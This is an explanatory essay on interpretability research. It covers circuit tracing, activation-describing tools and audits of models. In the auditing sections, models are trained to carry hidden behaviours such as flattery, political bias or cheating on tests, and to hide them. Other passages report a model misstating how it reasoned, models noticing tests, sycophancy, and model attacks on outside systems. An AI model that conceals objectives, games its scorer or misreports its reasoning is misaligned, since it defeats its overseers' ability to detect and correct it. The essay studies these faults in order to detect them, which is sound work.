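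They see two other uses for it. One is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger models contain the same circuits. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them, and to concentrate on a narrow subject such as deception. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

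Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient than limiting how many weights are non-zero. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different numbers of neurons and different limits on how many could fire at once. According to their fitted formula, a model limited to eight active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to predict text equally well. Mixture-of-experts models already expand their layers by more than that, so the researchers suggest that large interpretable models may not have to sacrifice ability. They have tested only five-layer models trained on children's stories.

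## What full access to the weights has delivered so far

Researchers can read and change every weight in a network, but complete access has not been enough to explain how these systems work. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether it would be enough for a computer chip. They asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience, given unlimited data, would lead to the explanation that engineers already had.

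### The microprocessor study

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had removed its casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire, and remove any transistor. The behaviours they studied were the start-up of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

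Removing the transistors one at a time showed that 1,565 could be removed without effect, 1,560 were needed for all three games, and the remaining 385 were needed for only one or two. Those 385 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods also found patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, although the five that Jonas and Kording examined are not directly involved in setting brightness. An algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections, but the chip has only one physical type. A method for detecting which regions influence others correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the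 accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals, some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. This did not explain how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. Engineering students learn that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, and that these parts consist of logic gates made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

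One objection is that engineers designed the chip's hierarchy. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a brain has one. If it doesn't, a method that fails to find the chip's layers might still find whatever organises a brain. Jonas and Kording also warned against generalising from chips to brains, which evolved, work in parallel and have neurons with far more inputs than a transistor. But they thought the chip should have been the easier case, because it is small, deterministic and made of identical parts.

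They also suggested that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they study one narrow task, such as closing a quotation mark. Researchers can record everything in a neural network, as they can in the chip, but no engineer decided what each part should do, which is also true of a brain.

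### What circuit tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed published account of a commercial language model is still the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the experiment with Dallas and Sacramento. Its method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes, works on one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers run the prompt through the replacement network, whose features stand in for Haiku's feed-forward neurons. They copy Haiku's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the replacement's activations differ from Haiku's.
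2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then discard the weak contributions.
3. They group features with related meanings by hand, which gives a diagram of perhaps a dozen steps.
4. They suppress or strengthen those groups in Haiku itself and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". The same edit at other positions had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems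 they examined.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's internal computation contradicted its own account. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, as people learn at school. In another case, the researchers gave Haiku a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, and found that it worked backwards from the hint to invent the intermediate steps.

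Lindsey and colleagues write that the method gives satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts. On those, they say, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. In its summary, Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If failed attempts also take two hours, one person can explain about one prompt per working day.

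Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that in 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs a single task. The components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

Tracing also leaves out a lot. Because it copies the attention patterns, it doesn't explain why the model draws on one token when processing another, and nobody can interpret the corrections. Lindsey and colleagues thought the method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety. A search that found nothing wrong would therefore be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

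### Putting activations into words

Researchers have since trained language models to describe activations directly, which is much quicker than tracing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the vector. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable, but they were readable and became more informative as training continued.

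Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods. Anthropic also applied it to conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data, and found signs of test awareness in less than 1% of them.

The descriptions can also be wrong. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they include false statements about the text the model has just read, and more training does not reduce their frequency. A reader can check these statements against the text, but can't check statements about the model's intentions this way. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by modifying the method. They also found that long training can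 make the descriptions less useful for some kinds of audit, even though results on every test improved at first.

Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), four oracles answered between 17% and 65% of test questions correctly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists invented and vague answers among the main problems, and its improved training made the oracles only slightly more capable. Oracles are also difficult to test, because an oracle may recover the text from the activations and answer from that text alone.

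### Audits with and without internal access

Researchers can measure the value of access directly by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and could search its training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model, so the weights may not have made the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the experiment with AI agents as investigators. Agents that could read natural-language descriptions of the activations did better than the others, and sometimes succeeded without the training data.

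Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger comparison, also with AI investigators. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator could chat with the model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another language model write many varied opening passages for the target model to continue, and it raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals.

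Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and made matters worse with others, depending on how the researchers had trained them:

| Training that created the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from internal tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents describing it | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Chats demonstrating it | Examples of not confessing | less than 1 point |
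| Documents describing it | Examples of both, with confession penalised | −3.5 points |
| Chats demonstrating it | Examples of both, with confession penalised | −3.8 points |

In one of the easier models, which was biased against AI regulation, SAE latents about governance and regulation led investigators to the right subject. They found the bias in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 by chat alone, but two text-only tools reached 15. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the investigators saw SAE latents about the format of competitive programming problems but still asked only general questions about puzzles and code, so the latents did not lead them to the cheating.

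Chatting with a model can succeed in such tests simply because its replies reveal the answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a copy might be given ten facts about a car and use at most four of them to decide whether to buy it. Some copies explained their rule truthfully, some explained it falsely and some were not trained to explain it. Investigators saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

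When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the unsuccessful tools mainly reflected which facts the model had read and their values, while the gradients reflected which facts changed the decision.

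*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviours that arose naturally instead of planting them. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. The researchers asked a strong language model to predict, from the original conversation and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour. SAEs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions. This held for predictors from three companies.

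The tools usually revealed both the topic of the edit and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them or run the edited prompt, because it could then have found the answer by experiment. Their results are therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to predict behaviour, but do not show how much a researcher can learn by intervening.

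Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had reached a similar view earlier, announcing in March 2025 that they would give SAEs lower priority. According to AI Frontiers, SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The company didn't abandon SAEs, and it published the second Gemma Scope nine months later.

Tests with planted behaviours can be biased in either direction. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in its activations, which makes internal tools look better than they are. It can also damage the model, which may make the tools look worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their conversation had deteriorated and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. In a second set of 19 models,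 they tried the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to an earlier layer. It revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Some of the poor results for internal tools may therefore come from damaged test models, although this cannot explain the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who planted no behaviours.

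### How a perfect intervention can mislead

Researchers can set any component's activation to any value and measure the exact effect, but the result may not show what the component normally does. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever a + c is greater than 1. Component a represents the strength of the evidence, while c is used for an unrelated task and stays at zero on these questions. Setting c to 2 makes the model answer "yes" every time, even though c normally has no effect on these answers.

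A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that component *a* doesn't matter. If a third component takes over whenever *a* is inactive, removing *a* changes nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on real networks in which later components partly made up for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varied with the input.

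They compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of the brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the bird recovers its song after neuroscientists permanently destroy the region. Sudden silencing also disturbs circuits that receive signals from the region, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on the region itself.

One of the tools in *AuditBench* added a direction associated with honesty to a language model's activations, to try to make it reveal its secret. The altered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigators followed these false leads. Their success rate fell from 35.5% with chat alone to 22.3% with the tool. Someone who did not know the right answer might have taken the confessions as proof that the tool worked.

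Strong edits need particular caution. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues could replace Texas with another US state fairly easily, but places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger edit. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit. Their method also holds the layers before the edit at fixed values, so some effects in those layers must agree with the diagram. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

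Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and predicting where and when an effect should appear, which later activations should change, and which should stay the same. A wrong explanation is less likely to pass this kind of test than one that checks only whether the final answer changes. But each test takes more work, and researchers with complete access to the weights still have to decide which explanations to test.

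### How hard it is to find a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John uses 26 of them. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144, so nobody could find the circuit by trying every combination. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked whether any method could do much better. They studied simple feed-forward networks and precisely defined many kinds of search, such as finding the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole on a particular input.

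Many searches for circuits in a neural network are provably NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the time growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many of the searches remain hard even if the circuit is small or an approximate answer is acceptable. Full access to the weights doesn't remove this difficulty, because the proofs already assume that the researcher knows every weight.

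These proofs are about the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that some less ambitious searches are quick, such as finding a circuit that works and has at least one part it can't do without. The results mainly rule out a fast general method that is guaranteed to find the smallest possible circuit, which researchers rarely need.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, argues more broadly but less formally that large AI systems, like ecosystems, are probably computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their behaviour faster than by running them. If so, better access would make interpretability only moderately faster than neuroscience. A commenter replied that rough predictions are often enough. We cannot predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who knows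 roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Likewise, a researcher who can't predict a model's every reply might still discover that it checks whether it is being tested, and the post doesn't show that such discoveries are impossible.

### Do biologists know more with worse access?

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argue on its website that full access to the weights has achieved little. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, they write that biochemists understand internal organs far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI, even though biochemists can't read out the position of every atom. They also write that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs. They take this as a sign that interpretability is hard.

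Soares and Yudkowsky's standard for success is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could fully explain what every number in it meant. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this with one of the best demonstrations they had seen by late 2024, in which the research group Transluce asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. The model chose 9.11. Some of its most active neurons were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9, and when Transluce suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

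Soares and Yudkowsky concede that biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and have had far more funding. They guess that in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. This weakens their argument considerably, because if biologists know more as a result of having had more time and money, the difference doesn't show that networks are harder to understand. Researchers may even have learned more about networks for the effort spent. Lindsey and colleagues published circuits they found in Haiku five months after the date in the model's name, while worm biologists have had a wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot explain everything the animal does.

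Biology would also fail the Deep Blue test, since no biologist can state the full meaning of every molecule in a cell. But much of what biologists know is about organs, cell types and inherited wiring, and applies to every member of a species. Circuit tracing has mostly produced explanations of single prompts in a single model. More funding would produce more of these explanations, but wouldn't by itself provide categories like organs and cell types, which let biologists apply what they learn from one animal to the next.

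### Does a large model have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that more effort would be enough. In their AI Frontiers essay, they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation can cover the main patterns, but it leaves out the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

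This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. "Haiku works out the state, then its capital" is a short and useful account of one answer, even though nobody could rebuild Haiku from it. A biology textbook is likewise much shorter than a full description of an animal. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a safety researcher often needs to know whether there are any exceptions.

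Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, much as meteorologists study pressure systems rather than individual molecules. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that mechanisms exist at several levels, such as cells, organs and ecosystems, and that no level is the only correct one. A mechanistic explanation does not have to begin with the smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach also requires activations, so they disagree with the rest of the field mostly about how to use internal access.

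Some researchers think the small parts are clearer than they look. Cammarata, one of the researchers who studied InceptionV1's curve detectors, argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the model's confusing late layers. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If this is right, they may often not need SAEs. But Jonas and Kording's experiment is a reason for caution, because a transistor's activity can match something on the screen without revealing what the transistor is for.

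Christopher Potts of Stanford defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, though people chose only the training procedure and not the mechanisms it produces. The microprocessor was also closed, deterministic and made by people, and the methods of neuroscience still failed to explain it.

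Potts is less confident about safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began agreeing with users too much. People noticed this from its replies, traced the cause by ordinary analysis, and fixed it by changing the later training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term, when such tests may stop working.

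Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team now uses internal methods to investigate real incidents, including attacks by Anthropic's models on outside computer systems. But the team has moved away from its aim of fully explaining networks by taking them apart, and now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

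### Who has access

Access to a closed model's internals is still mostly limited to the developer's staff, so almost all the detailed work on Claude comes from Anthropic.

Outsiders can now use some of the same tools on open-weight models. In May 2025, Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software for popular open models, along with a website where people can trace a prompt without installing anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published natural language autoencoders for open models, and the *AuditBench* and *Pando* models are public too. Outsiders can therefore repeat many of these experiments, though not the ones on Claude.

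Since late 2026, a few outside evaluators have had more access to closed models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

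## Repeating the analysis automatically for each new model

An evaluator with access to a new model can start with the programs researchers wrote for the previous one. Worm biologists have no equivalent. To know a second species as well as they know *C. elegans*, they would have to slice and photograph its nervous system, breed mutants and kill its neurons one type at a time.

A program can record a new model's activations, train an SAE on them, label the latents and repeat any fixed set of tests. People still have to adapt the code when a developer changes the design, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3's residual stream. They also have to choose what to look for and decide whether an explanation is good enough to act on. AI systems are starting to do parts of this work.

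### Labelling latents without people

An SAE can have millions of latents, far too many to label by hand. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual automatic procedure in 2023, for single neurons, and others soon applied it to SAEs:

1. A program runs a large collection of text through the model and keeps the passages that excite the latent most.
2. A language model reads those passages and writes a short description of what they have in common, such as "Olympic athletes".
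3. A language model that sees only the description predicts how active the latent will be on new passages, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations.

Bills and colleagues scored a description by the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. A version that takes less compute scores only predictions of whether the latent fires on each passage. If it fires on half of the passages, random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

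A description can score well and still be too broad. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a latent in Gemma 3 27B labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In the passages that activate it most, the token with the highest activation is consistently "forever". Randomly chosen test passages would seldom expose the problem, because the ones containing "forever" fit the label and nearly all the others have nothing to do with lasting states. To detect it, the scorer would need passages that contain "eternal" but not "forever".

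The test passages may also be too similar to the ones used to produce the label, for instance if nearly all are in English. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one into the other without changing a word, so any difference in how a latent responds must come from the script.

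Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran them through Gemma 3 27B. Karne selected latents that fired at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning. The table gives the share of cases in which one of these latents failed to fire on another version of the same sentence.

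| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, latents failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. One latent labelled "political leaders" did not fire on a Cyrillic sentence about a leader named Hu giving advice to developing countries. The selection exaggerates Serbian's gap with English and Russian, since every latent had already fired on those two languages. But it favoured neither Serbian script, so the scripts' figures of 25.6% and 34.6% can be compared fairly. The order of the columns also matches how common each form is on the web. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian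 of less than 0.3%.

A better labeller would probably not help. Labels from Claude Sonnet and from a small Gemini model gave almost the same results, which suggests that the latents themselves respond less reliably to rarer forms. Karne points out that a more general latent may fire instead, in which case the model still represents the content. Someone who monitors a single latent for deception could still miss it. Karne suggests collecting the passages in step 1 from several languages, but has not tested this. The sentences are public, so researchers can repeat the test on each new model's labels.

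### Training a model to describe activations

A label has to cover everything a latent responds to, whereas other tools describe one activation at a time. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are the most developed of these tools. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy rebuilds the activation from that description.

The copies can't do this at first because neither has been given an activation in this form before. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore summarizes many short texts, and both copies train on these summaries paired with the activations at the end of each text. The rebuilt activations then explain about 30–40% of the variance. In the main stage, the writer generates descriptions and gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, while the rebuilder learns from the same descriptions. This raises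 the variance explained to 60–80%.

The two copies could invent a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations were only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and its activation at the line break produced a description that repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

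The tool also helped investigate a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

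Rebuilding an activation accurately from its description is still weak evidence that the description is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Chalnev's similar tool, whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the tool did. A description can be specific enough to identify an activation without describing it well. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore tests separately how much someone can predict from a description without seeing the text, and whether the text supports the description's claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes are true more often than claims about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the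 descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

For Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Using the tool is harder to scale than training it. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens.

Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, require less compute. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations it was given. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion.

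The oracles were then tested, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of the same models. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word but never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In most of the other cases it gave a wrong answer, and its answers don't show when it is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* offers a partial remedy, which is to have the oracle score each answer on a list supplied by the investigator. This made all four oracles in the study more accurate and gave the most useful measure of confidence. However, it requires an investigator who can list the possible answers, and so already has a good idea of what to look for.

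Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use two models. One reconstructs the original text from the activation, and the other answers questions using only that reconstruction. A person can then read the reconstruction and check whether it supports the answer.

### Reusing one explainer on other models

Training a new explainer for every model would take up some of the time that automation saves. Versions of the same model from different points in training may not each need a new one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train their tool on an early version of a Claude model and find that it also works well on later versions, though they have not studied this carefully.

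Meng and colleagues tested reuse more systematically with SAEVerbalizer, a language model that writes labels for SAE latents without being given any example passages. A latent's direction is added to the model's activations at one layer. The earlier layers stay fixed, and the later layers are trained to write the latent's label. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, after another model had filtered out the vague and poorly supported ones.

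With 48,000 training labels, the version built on Gemma 3 27B agreed with Neuronpedia on 52% of 1,000 latents it had not seen. Without training, the same model agreed on less than 2%. The trained version had 64% agreement on a different SAE for the same layer.

A latent from another model has a direction in that model's activation space, which the explainer cannot read. Meng and colleagues therefore trained a small adapter to translate. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a matrix W and a constant vector b, so that an activation x in the new model becomes approximately the explainer's activation for the same token:

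y ≈ Wx + b

A latent's direction v is a change in the activation, so what matters is how the output changes when v is added to x:

(W(x + v) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wv

Because the constant cancels, multiplying the direction by W is enough. Fitting the adapter requires only ordinary text, with no labels for the new model.

For Gemma 3 1B, labels from the borrowed 27B explainer agreed with Neuronpedia's on 18.2% of latents, compared with 17.6% for an explainer trained on the 1B model itself. For Gemma 3 4B, using the borrowed explainer reduced agreement from 37.6% to 32.8%. These figures measure agreement with existing labels, which are themselves imperfect.

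The test was also easier than the task researchers would face when new models come out quickly. All the models came from one family and divided text into the same tokens, and the explainer was much larger than the models it explained. Researchers who reused last year's explainer would often need it to explain a newer model that was larger than the explainer and might use different tokens, which Meng and colleagues did not test.

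### AI agents as investigators

Someone still has to turn labels and descriptions into an account of how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes agents that choose and run methods such as probes, SAEs and circuit tracing, then decide what to try next.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers. Other researchers had trained these to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, so each of the 163 components had a known correct explanation. The agent looked at a component's activity, proposed an explanation of what the component did, and wrote code to test the explanation by changing the component. If the test contradicted the explanation, the agent tried another.

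| Model running the agent | Components put in the right category | Tasks described correctly | Code that ran without errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belonged to one of the five categories, and an agent that always chose that category would have scored 44%. When the agents had to describe a component's role in their own words, their average scores were between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with a sensible idea but failed to test it properly because their plan was incomplete or their code was faulty. In a natural circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly.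 Newer models would probably do better, particularly at writing code.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared the results of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 with six published human analyses. The agent came fairly close to the experts but usually did not match them. It designed its own experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component, but this had no consistent advantage over giving the same model a fixed set of results and asking for an answer.

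Haklay and colleagues then found that Opus could give one of the answers from memory. When asked about the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John, it listed the heads and their functions without running any experiments, although it had not mentioned recognising the circuit during the analysis. To test whether it was using the experimental results at all, they mixed in more and more scrambled ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply once scrambled results made up over 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't relying only on memory. With less scrambling, its accuracy hardly dropped, which could mean either that it was recalling the answer or that the pattern was still detectable.

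Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. One head in Pythia-160M had been described as attending to the previous token, but in a wider sample of 150 texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts' answer.

A new model has no published answers to compare with, so Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that works without them. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The experts' groupings of heads generally did well on this test, random groupings did badly, and the agent's groupings fell in between. A program can run the test on any model, but it checks only whether heads belong together, not whether the agent described their job correctly.

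Both studies gave the agent the circuit and asked only for an explanation. The closest thing to a whole investigation is an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which agents audited the model trained to exploit its scorer's known biases. The model did this through quirks such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic reports that agents with natural language autoencoders found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoders succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

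That is a large improvement, but the agent still failed about six times out of seven. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all of it, because those with all the data expected the problem to be in the later stages and spent their time there. Sheshadri and colleagues saw related failures in *AuditBench*, where agents underused a good tool, could not pick out the useful part of its output, or did not draw the right conclusion from it.

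### How much of a model's service an analysis can cover

Suppose that researchers start work when a model is released and need c months to understand it, and that the model serves for L months. They then understand it for this share of its service:

1 − c/L

If c is larger than L, the share is zero.

| Time needed (c) | Model serves 12 months | Model serves 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 83% | 92% |
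| 6 months | 50% | 75% |
| 14 months | 0% | 42% |

Researchers can analyze a new model sooner by using faster tools or by reusing what they learned about the previous model. If a model is in service for a year, each month cut from an analysis that takes a year or less adds about eight percentage points to coverage, the share of the model's service period that remains when the analysis is finished. If reusing old findings eliminated six-sevenths of the work in a 14-month analysis, the rest would take two months, and coverage would rise from zero to 83%.

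By the dates given earlier, Anthropic published its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's workspace about nine months into the model's 14-month life, leaving about 36% of that life. This figure overstates how long the model was understood, because the formula counts a model as fully understood once the analysis is finished, and the study covered only one aspect of Sonnet 4.5.

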